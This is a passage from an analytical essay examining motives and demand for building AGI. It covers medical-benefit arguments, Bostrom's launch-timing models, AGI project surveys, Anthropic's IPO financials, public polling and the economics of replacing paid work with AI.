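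Slow experiments limit how much time faster thinking can save. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers developing a new drug spend three years thinking and nine years running experiments and trials. Instant thinking would shorten the process by only a quarter, from twelve years to nine. Amodei's forecast therefore requires the experiments and trials to take less time too. He expects AI to run many projects side by side, to develop better substitutes for tests on animals and people, and to find drugs so effective that a short trial is enough to show they work. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks a delay of about a year per drug is compatible with his forecast.

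His main evidence that a lack of intelligence limits biology is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the field's progress. The same researchers often make several of them, frequently on small budgets and years after the discoveries became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

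These examples are less clear-cut than Amodei suggests. Researchers worked out what CRISPR does for bacteria only after others had sequenced enough viruses to reveal matching stretches of DNA, so the delay was partly due to a lack of data. He also mentions the inventor of mRNA vaccines, who went without support for years, but a more intelligent inventor would have faced the same funders.

Some diseases plainly persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the 1950s, but it still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poorer countries. Amodei accepts that wiping out infectious disease everywhere depends on addressing poverty and inequality. His argument fits Alzheimer's and many cancers much better, because nobody knows how to cure them.

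In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) doubts that general intelligence is as valuable as AI researchers assume. Horseshoe crabs have survived without it for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which already faces dangers of its own making. Klotz thinks that even an AGI that did what people wanted would inherit the tendency to create such dangers. This objection somewhat weakens Good's claim that humanity's survival depends on greater intelligence. It has little bearing on the hope of curing cancer, because a species can survive for a long time even if its members die young.

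### Whether narrower AI would do

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, calls new medicines, materials and science admirable goals but questions whether they require AGI. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that what sets AGI apart is that it can fully replace people who work with their minds. Other AI can help those people get more done.

AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, supports Aguirre's objection. It won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, although it can't write an email or plan an experiment. DeepMind made its most celebrated contribution to biology without solving intelligence, which slightly weakens the case for solving intelligence first.

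Amodei considers AlphaFold, "a narrow tool in a narrow domain", a proof of principle. He thinks the larger gains will come from a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, tells people or robots how to run them, and invents new methods. Someone could build a separate tool for each of those jobs, but a person would still have to decide what to try next and connect the results.

General models have since produced results that people might once have expected only from specialized ones. In 2024 DeepMind used two specialized programs to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A year later, general models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold. In *Import AI 445*, Clark (February 2026) reported AI proofs in frontier mathematics. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (June 2025) describes a test on very hard simulated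 cases. Its system, built on general language models, was right 85.5% of the time, against about 20% for physicians, who could not consult reference materials as they would at work.

So generality seems to help, but it doesn't follow that these goals need AGI in Aguirre's sense. A model can prove a theorem when a mathematician asks it to without being able to take over the mathematician's job. Mathematics also avoids most of Amodei's limits, because proofs don't require laboratory experiments and computers can check them. Diagnosis is closer to the promised benefits, but a correct diagnosis doesn't produce a cure where none exists.

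Amodei thinks the rate of major discoveries could rise tenfold if there were "a lot more talented, creative researchers", but these could be people. Good had already met a similar objection from the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be poor value, but replied that for about twice the price it could probably be ultraintelligent. Today's developers could add that a new scientist takes decades to raise and train, while they can copy a trained model almost at once.

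### The price of waiting

If narrower AI or more scientists could eventually produce the same cures, AGI's advantage would be speed. Aguirre accepts that curing disease and extending life would be good, but asks whether doing so sooner makes up for the risk.

Bostrom has given two answers, which differ because they count different people. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he estimated how many people could live if humanity spread through space, and counted each year of delay as a loss of lives that could have been lived. But he concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay loses only a tiny fraction of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction loses all of it. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

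In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, and most of the rest will be dead within decades. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to risk an operation.

His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone as unlikely to die as a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it increases the average remaining lifespan when

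**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any x below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the 40 years only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. A developer could also wait for safety research to reduce the risk, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long that would be worthwhile. In his basic model, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and another year of research would lower it to 18%. Waiting would raise the chance of success from 80% to 82%, but only 97.5% of people would survive the year, so each person's chance of benefiting would still be about 80%. If research cut the risk to 10% instead, waiting would clearly be better.

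For short delays, though, an annual death rate of 2.5% is too high. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. The basic model gives a child the same chance of dying next year as a great-grandparent, so it overstates the deaths during a one-year pause about threefold. At the real death rate, even the small improvement from 20% to 18% would justify a one-year wait.

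Bostrom then adds complications, including people's preference for earlier benefits and their reluctance to gamble with their lives. In many of these versions, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. He expects safety research to move fastest during the pause, because researchers can study the real system.

He also concedes that a medical breakthrough from less advanced AI would be a reason to wait much longer. If people could count on age-related decline slowing by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in fifty years, when it would be much safer. This strengthens Aguirre's objection, because the case for hurrying to build AGI weakens as narrower AI becomes able to do more for medicine.

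Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician whose views on AI owe a great deal to Bostrom, was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, including people's wish for them to exist. He also doubts that ordinary people want what the model assumes. He thinks most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

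Haggstrom's main complaint is that a developer who launches superintelligence chooses for everybody without their consent, whereas a heart patient chooses whether to have the operation. He thinks developers should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and polls give little sign that they would get it. Bostrom could reply that delay also imposes a choice on people, particularly the old and the sick, who may not live to see the benefits. That is true, but failing to rescue someone is different from exposing them to a new danger without asking.

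Bostrom doesn't present *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as his final view. When he posted it online, he wrote that other important factors would also affect the best timing, and that an analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk "might never get done". Haggstrom considers this a convenient way to avoid responsibility for the paper's conclusion. For anyone who cares about future people, the 2003 argument still counts against that conclusion.

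A developer who cares nothing for strangers could also accept the 2026 argument, because they may still want to live for 1,400 years. That benefit would belong to the part of V that covers the developer's own gains, but the rule for deciding to build includes those gains only in the form of profit or the pleasure of discovery.

### What AGI projects say they are for

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, has twice tried to list every active AGI project and categorize its stated goals. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72. Both surveys used only public material, such as websites, scholarly papers and news articles.

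The team also searched again for projects that had been active in 2017, using the wider methods of the second survey, and found 70. Baum had missed 25 of these, some of which had not been public at the time. A project could state more than one goal:

| Stated goal | Active in 2017, first search (45 projects) | Active in 2017, wider search (70 projects) | Active in 2020 (72 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
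| Benefit to humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Could not tell | 10 | 17 | 18 |

Benefit to humanity overtook knowledge as the most common goal between the two surveys. The wider search was enough to reverse the order by itself, because it found many small private companies, which tend to talk about helping people. The lead then grew by a smaller amount between 2017 and 2020. In 2020, five projects also wanted to benefit advanced beings, possibly including the AGI itself, three wanted to help ecosystems and three wanted to help animals.

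Goals differed sharply by type of institution. Of the 45 projects at companies in 2020, 26 had a stated goal of benefiting humanity. Of the 15 at universities, 12 had knowledge as a stated goal, much like the reason Hinton gave Bostrom for doing AI research. Only three projects had profit as a stated goal, and three companies explicitly rejected it.

It is hard to believe that only three of the projects wanted to make money, as Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge. The number is low because they counted only explicit statements of a goal, so a company that advertised AGI as a business product didn't count as seeking profit unless it said profit was a goal. They also ignored statements by parent companies, so nothing Google told its shareholders could affect the entry for DeepMind. No project said it was seeking military advantage or the personal benefit of its builders, but few would admit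 to either on a website.

A project's stated goal reveals little about why its funders pay for it. Of the nine projects with military connections, eight named knowledge as a goal, but most of the nine received money from military research agencies, which presumably had other reasons for funding them. Likewise, a researcher at an AI company can sincerely want to cure disease while the company's investors want a return.

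The survey also gives a hobbyist's project the same weight as DeepMind. In 2020, 53 of the 72 projects were in the two smallest size categories, with up to about 15 full-time staff, and only four were large. Another 39 described themselves as working on AGI but showed little sign of doing so, perhaps because the label attracted attention. The researchers collected most of their data between June and September 2020, before Anthropic or xAI existed and two years before ChatGPT. The totals are therefore weak evidence about the few companies that now spend most of the money.

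Part of Amodei's essay weakens the explanation that AI companies are driven by the need for cures. He writes that AI's development and many of its benefits seem inevitable, and that "powerful market forces" drive them. If so, the industry builds AI because of those forces, though the need for cures may be why he is glad that AI is coming. He also says that he had avoided dwelling on the benefits because AI companies that do so can sound like propagandists.

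Critics suggest less generous motives. Aguirre thinks companies and governments want control over who gets the benefits, because they equate intelligence with power. Haggstrom guesses that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does. Both infer private motives from public writing, as GCRI's researchers did, but without rules for classifying the text.

DeepMind's conduct is better evidence that developers care about benefits to others. By 2022 it had released AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins for free, although drug companies would surely have paid for many of them. But in 2024 it restricted commercial use of AlphaFold 3, while its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, used the technology to design drugs.

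Like OpenAI's purchases of computing power, most other spending fits more than one motive, because a developer that plans to solve intelligence first can call even a better programming model the fastest route to a cancer cure. The motives should become easier to tell apart once a model can do valuable medical research on its own, because a developer that wants cures would then give that research scarce computing power even when programmers would pay more to use it.

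## What customers and the public ask for

OpenAI chose its goal years before it had anything to sell. It launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit that meant to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". When a journalist asked Altman on stage in the spring of 2019 how OpenAI planned to make money, he replied, "We have no idea how we may one day generate revenue." He had told investors that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but Altman insisted that he meant it.

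Merchant (2024) opens *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, with this exchange and sees no reason to doubt Altman's honesty. Merchant concludes that OpenAI had no business model before DALL-E, its image generator, and ChatGPT. That is slightly too strong, because OpenAI had started selling programmers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020, though few people outside the software business had heard of it.

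ChatGPT changed this more or less by accident. OpenAI released it in November 2022 as a free "research preview", and its popularity surprised the people who built it. Google had similar chatbots but had held them back, partly for fear of bad press. Google then declared an internal "code red" and hurried to release one. OpenAI's sales were running at $3.4 billion a year by mid-2024 and over $40 billion by August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

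According to Merchant, AI companies put their business models together quickly, even haphazardly, to profit from this popularity, pay for computing and keep investors happy. Investors had tolerated the lack of a plan because years of low interest rates had got them used to backing enormous promises. But low rates can't be the whole explanation, because the US central bank started raising them in the month OpenAI launched, and its main rate was above 2% when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019.

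OpenAI, then, was trying to build AGI before customers had shown any demand by paying. Money was still a consideration, since Altman's promise to investors was a bet that AGI would be worth a fortune to someone. People may also have had a use for a good chatbot in 2019, but they couldn't show it by paying because nobody could sell them one.

Demand from paying customers can't explain why the first developers began, but it helps explain why others followed and how the work became so expensive. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, before ChatGPT, but released their chatbot, Claude, into the market ChatGPT had opened. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, when public demand for such products was already clear.

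### What Anthropic's customers pay

Anthropic's S-1 and its November amendment contain unusually detailed figures on what customers pay for frontier AI. For the early years, the best available figures are "run rates", which project a short period of recent sales over a full year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's run rate at $87 million in January 2024, roughly what it was at the end of 2023. The run rate reached $1 billion by December 2024 and $9 billion by the end of 2025.

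Revenue actually received in a fast-growing year is much lower than the run rate at the end of it. In 2025 it was nearly $4.6 billion, about twelve times the 2024 figure, as Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. The 2026 figures come from Fortune and from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*:

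| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $4.6 billion | Loss of more than $8 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | Loss of about $1.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. The charge used no cash and does not measure customer demand.

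Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers were each paying at least $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier. Net revenue retention, which compares what the same customers pay now with what they paid a year ago, was about 900%. Existing customers were therefore paying roughly nine times as much, which suggests they found the product useful.

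This demand is broad, but spending is still small relative to company budgets. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Those payments made up less than 0.1% of the companies' total expenses in the third quarter. The companies could easily afford to spend much more, but they could also stop paying Anthropic without noticing much difference.

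Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts think much of this was distillation, in which customers pay for Claude's answers mainly to train their own models.

### Spending before the sales arrive

Anthropic has committed to spend many times its annual revenue on computing. A draft of its S-1 listed at least $518 billion in commitments, and the amendment of November 2, 2026 listed about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments outside that total.

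At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, so the $895.4 billion equals about thirteen years' worth. The payments stretch over about two decades and would average $45 billion a year, which Anthropic could already cover if it had no other costs. But several of the largest contracts end by 2033 or 2036, so payments will be larger in the earlier years. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup the spending.

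Anthropic must pay many of these bills even if customers don't come. In late October, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put the company's computing deals at $630 billion, of which about 70% could not be cancelled. Many customers, however, can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

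A data centre takes years to plan and build, so a company that waited for orders before starting would have nothing to deliver. The gap between spending and revenue, which critics sometimes take as a sign that there is no real demand for AI, can therefore exist even when demand is real. Anthropic ordered too little computing and, in the third quarter, spent $5.0 billion on short-term deals at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. This was the main reason it fell back into an operating loss, along with a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Anthropic would be unlikely to pay such prices if it had too few customers, although some of that computing probably went into research.

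In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to answer customers' requests, and several times as much on computing to develop future models. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, nearly seven times the computing cost of serving customers. The cost of developing models that nobody can buy yet pushes the company towards a loss.

So the spending is a bet on future demand, and such bets can fail even when the demand is real. In the late 1990s, telephone companies laid far more optical cable than they could use. Internet traffic grew enormously, but many of those companies went bankrupt before it had grown enough. Anthropic can get out of some of its commitments more easily. For example, either side can end its deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with 90 days' notice.

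The big technology companies are making the same bet with more money. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) gives their plans for capital spending, which means money for long-lived assets such as buildings and chips:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
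| Meta | Up to $145 billion |

That adds up to as much as $740 billion, compared with the figure of about $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reported for 2025. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, these four and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years. It also reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in.

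These sums are poor measures of how much anyone is spending on AGI. They include Amazon's warehouses and the computers that choose advertisements for Facebook. Adding them to Anthropic's commitments would count many of the same machines twice, because Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These three companies are also Anthropic's investors and customers, so some of the money that looks like outside demand has come from its own suppliers. A data centre can serve today's chatbots as well as it can train an AGI, so its owner must expect customers for some kind of AI but needn't expect AGI.

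### Who uses AI, and what they get from it

More than a billion people use AI, but only about a quarter of US businesses do, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) reports that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.

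The two surveys can both be right, although one share is twice the other. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a bank as one business each, while Gallup counts employees, many of whom work for large companies. An employee can also use a chatbot without the employer knowing about it or paying for it.

Returns on AI are harder to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than before. These are managers' own estimates, and managers may not know whether AI or something else caused a good year. Still, if AI were already transforming most of the companies that use it, more of them would probably report an effect.

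Anthropic's customers are spending nine times as much even though most companies see no effect on profit, partly because these are different groups. McKinsey surveyed a wide range of companies, whereas most of the spending at Anthropic comes from heavy users, many of whom pay for help with software. Some companies are probably also buying AI because they expect to profit from it later or fear being left behind. Those purchases are real demand, but they will continue only if the benefits appear.

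### The best model or the cheapest

Developers who want to sell AGI need customers who will pay for extra ability. If most buyers would be content with a cheap, adequate model, the case for spending hundreds of billions on a better one is much weaker.

Customers move quickly to new models, which is one sign that ability matters to them. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). But this figure doesn't break revenue down by price, and Anthropic releases small, cheap models as well as large, expensive ones. Customers may also move to a new model simply because it is the default or costs less.

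Surveys of business spending have mostly broken it down by supplier. In November 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 people who make purchasing decisions at US companies. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models, up from 12% in 2023, and 54% of spending on coding. Anthropic charges premium prices, so many of these buyers evidently weren't looking for the cheapest option. However, Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's share may also partly reflect its higher prices, since a customer who sends the same number of requests to a cheap model and an expensive one will spend more on the expensive one.

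Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) measured use directly in *State of AI*, analysing about 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The tokens passed through OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch easily between hundreds of models. By late 2025, models that anyone can download, which are usually cheaper, handled about a third of the traffic. Across models, those priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Price therefore seems to have mattered surprisingly little, but expensive models also tend to be better, which would hide some of its effect. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since large companies generally buy directly from developers or cloud providers.

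Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144% growth the quarter before. Williams suggests that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, may be nearing saturation. Mowshowitz thinks growth more likely slowed because Anthropic's models had become less impressive relative to its rivals', and partly because of seasonal weakness. If Mowshowitz is right, customers still wanted the best model and some found it elsewhere. Better models should then bring growth back, whereas they would do little in a saturated market.

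Price also affected demand. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so customers were using considerably more AI. Because the models improved as prices fell, it is almost impossible to tell whether customers cared more about quality or price.

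Buyers probably care about both low cost and reliability on the one hand and greater ability on the other, with the balance depending on the work. A company that wants to sort a million customer emails needs a model that is cheap and rarely makes mistakes. A company looking for security flaws in its banking software may be willing to pay a hundred times as much per request for a model that finds one more. Only the second company wants anything like superhuman ability, and it wants it in just one field.

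### What people tell pollsters

Public support is much weaker than sales. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation, which the institute describes as the status quo.

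The 64% includes both people who would welcome superintelligence after a convincing safety test and people who want a permanent ban. It is also easy to agree that something that sounds dangerous should be proven safe first, and respondents didn't have to consider what they might lose by waiting. The institute had an interest in the result and had published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence in the same month. But a more neutral wording would have to change a very large share of the answers to turn 5% into a majority.

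AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked about AI more generally in October 2026 and reported the main result in its title, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The question about pace concerned AI as people know it, and someone who wants slower progress on chatbots may never have thought about superintelligence. In the same poll, 21% of adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

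People respond much more favorably to AI when pollsters name a benefit. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Yet about two-thirds thought AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines.

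Comparing Pew's question about medicines with the institute's question about superhuman AI can't show how much the wording matters, because the surveys used different samples and asked about different things. A better test would randomly ask half of one sample about "superintelligence" and the other half about "AI that could cure cancer". Even those results would be hard to interpret, because people who say yes to the cure may be imagining something like AlphaFold, and supporting "at least a small role" for AI doesn't mean wanting it to take over medical research. The surveys support both the claim that people want AI to find medicines and the claim that they don't want superintelligence built under present conditions.

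Subscribers who fear superintelligence have little reason to cancel, because each would lose a useful tool without noticeably slowing the industry. Regulation, which they could vote for, would at least bind everyone. Subscribing to an AI service therefore doesn't show that people are insincere when they tell pollsters they fear superintelligence.

### How much sales reveal about demand for AGI

Nobody has bought a superintelligence, so current sales are only indirect evidence of demand for one. They do appear to pass Mowery and Rosenberg's test for demand. Anthropic's customers are buying far more than they did a year ago, although its prices have fallen. But the product also became much better during that year, so the change started as much with the developers as with the customers, who already needed software and found that AI could write it.

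A developer that has sold each of its last few models for more than they cost to run has good reason to think customers would pay for a slightly more capable one, but much less reason to think they would pay for a machine that can do nearly everything. A law firm might buy better legal research every year and have no use for a model that can also design a bridge. If specialized tools became cheaper or more reliable, the firm could switch to them, and its past spending on a general model would be no evidence that it wanted generality.

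Customers could still lead developers towards AGI without wanting it themselves. Suppose programmers pay for a model that can work alone for an hour, then for one that can work for a day, then for one that can manage a project, and lawyers and accountants do the same. None of these customers asks for AGI, but a developer that meets every request with a single model ends up with something close to it. Anthropic's dependence on recent models makes this quite plausible, because a developer that stopped improving its models would soon lose much of its revenue.

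Sales therefore explain much of why the effort continues at its present scale, though investors still pay for much of it in advance. Sales are much weaker evidence that customers want AGI, and no evidence that the public has agreed to it. They also leave a gap in V, because even $68 billion a year is small compared with what developers and their investors have committed. To justify those commitments, investors must expect AI to earn far more than companies now spend on software, and the largest budget it could draw on is what employers pay their workers.

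## The economic case: replacing paid work

Employers pay workers about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide, according to Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil in *Mechanize, Inc* (2025). They cited these figures when they launched Mechanize, a company that wants AI to do all of that work. Aguirre thinks those wages are why companies want AGI, and that only AGI could replace workers one for one. He adds that most companies and investors avoid discussing this in public.

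Sales of a machine that does accounting can grow further than sales of a tool for accountants, because a company can sell only as many tools as there are accountants, but it could sell the machine's work to anyone who wants some accounting done. Aguirre also thinks that people won't pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, while a company will pay that much to replace a worker. This is too simple, because banks pay roughly $30,000 a year for each Bloomberg terminal, and a tool that doubles what an accountant gets done is worth about as much as a machine that replaces one accountant.

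### Who says it openly

The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* describes the company's product as simulated workplaces, with email inboxes, chat channels and code editors, where AI models practise tasks and earn rewards for success. Besiroglu compared building one to creating "a very boring video game". Mechanize started with software development and does not train frontier models itself. Its founders expect most of AI's value to come from ordinary jobs rather than from Amodei's "geniuses in a data center".

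Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has invested in Mechanize, so at least one person at a frontier developer has put money into the idea of replacing paid work. But a start-up also gains attention by sounding extreme, and Mechanize's frankness about its goal doesn't show that the developers who buy from it share that goal.

Frontier developers are more guarded about replacing workers. Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but he presented this as a danger that governments should prepare for. Microsoft calls its assistant Copilot, which implies that a person is still in charge. SpaceX, which bought Musk's company xAI in February 2026, told investors it would send employees to help customers' workforces embrace AI, according to Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI*.

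Investors can be blunter about replacing paid work. Alex Brunicki of the venture capital firm Backed VC told *Fortune* that the market for products like Claude is "essentially the labor market" for the work those products do (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*).

In *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), Mechanize's founders argue that AI will assist workers only while its abilities are limited, and will later replace them because replacement is more competitive. They call the choice between the two a "false choice". In their example, someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

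### Why a digital worker might cost less

An AI could be worth employing even if it were no smarter than the person it replaced. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave early explanations of why. In January 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied similar ideas to business in *What fully automated firms will look like*, though he was only "25% sure" that the essay roughly described how such firms would work. Two of Mechanize's founders helped him develop the essay, and he later invested in their company, so it is not independent support for their views.

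The largest claimed advantage of AI workers is that they can be copied, which avoids the decades it takes to raise and train a person. Sotala notes that raising a child in the United States cost $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, while copying a trained AI costs nothing beyond the hardware to run it. Patel imagines Google with a million copies of its best engineers, including their skills and judgment, and thinks a firm could also copy whole teams that work well together. Hardware is a serious limit, though. Anthropic had to pay high prices for extra computing in the third quarter of 2026.

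Speed is another advantage. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10% faster than a person would gain more than an extra month each year. An AI could also work all 168 hours of the week, about four times a normal working week, and Sotala sees no need to build boredom into an AGI. But in April 2025 Barnett and colleagues complained that AI models couldn't carry out long plans "without going off the rails", so working longer did not necessarily mean getting more done.

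Developers pay to train a model only once, however many copies they run. If training costs $1 billion and the developer runs a million copies, that is $1,000 per copy, while a country that wants a million more doctors must pay for a million medical educations. Patel concludes that it would make sense to give AI workers expertise that would be absurdly expensive to give a person, such as PhDs in every relevant field. However, a doctor's training stays useful for decades, while most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A developer therefore has to earn its money back quickly.

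Copies could also share what they learn. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program synchronizing their databases, so that each would know everything that any of them had learned in the past hour. In Patel's version, a central AI executive absorbs what its copies learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision. Sotala cautions that minds can share a skill this way only if they can separate it from everything else they know. Customers may also object, since a law firm, for example, would not want an AI that had worked on its client's case to share what it learned with the other side.

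### The cost of a finished job

These advantages make each attempt at a job cheaper, but an employer wants a finished job. Suppose an attempt costs c, checking the result costs k, and the attempt succeeds with probability r. It takes 1/r attempts on average to get one success, so a finished job costs

**(c + k) / r**

A person's cost is the wage multiplied by the hours. Take a job that a person does in eight hours at $50 an hour, which comes to $400. With c at $5, k at $40 and r at 0.5, AI does the same job for $90:

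| Case | Cost of a finished job |
|---|---|
| c = $5, k = $40, r = 0.5 | $90 |
| Computing becomes free (c = $0) | $80 |
| Checking costs half as much (k = $20) | $50 |
| AI becomes more reliable (r = 0.9) | $50 |
| AI becomes less reliable (r = 0.1) | $450 |

Free computing saves only $10, so reliability and the cost of checking matter much more than the price of the AI. If the AI succeeds only 10% of the time (r = 0.1), the task would cost $400 even with free computing, the same as paying the person. At the original prices, the AI costs less than the person only if it succeeds more than about 11% of the time.

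Cheap checking can make up for poor reliability. A computer can test many kinds of software automatically. If this cuts k to $1, an AI that succeeds only one time in ten does the job for $60. In medicine or law, checking may take an expert nearly as long as doing the work. METR's time horizons are an incomplete guide to what employers will automate, because they measure the length of task at which r is 0.5 but not the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

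The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, that the checker is always right and that a failed attempt does no harm. It leaves out the cost of fitting AI into a business. But it also favors the person by assuming that they succeed the first time without anyone checking, and by leaving out recruitment, payroll taxes and other costs of employing people.

The most doubtful assumption is that attempts are independent, because an AI that fails a job it doesn't understand will probably fail it again. Suppose the AI can always do half of an employer's jobs and can never do the others. The average r is still 0.5, but retrying is pointless, so the employer pays $45 to make and check one attempt at each job, then pays a person $400 for each job the AI fails. The average cost per job is $245, which is less than $400 but nearly three times the formula's $90. Errors that the checker misses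 could cost far more, especially if an AI with access to company systems does something nobody asked for.

### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion market

Companies selling shares often quote a total addressable market, the revenue they would earn in a year if every possible customer bought from them. According to Nolan, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its market was worth more than $30 trillion. Anthropic had reportedly counted all the work that AI models could do.

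SpaceX had already claimed $28.5 trillion in the S-1 it filed in May, $26.5 trillion of it from AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*, gives the parts:

| Market | SpaceX's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| AI subscriptions for consumers | $760 billion |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion |
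| Satellite broadband and mobile service | $1.6 trillion |
| Space | $370 billion |

The total excludes China and Russia, and is about 1,500 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion.

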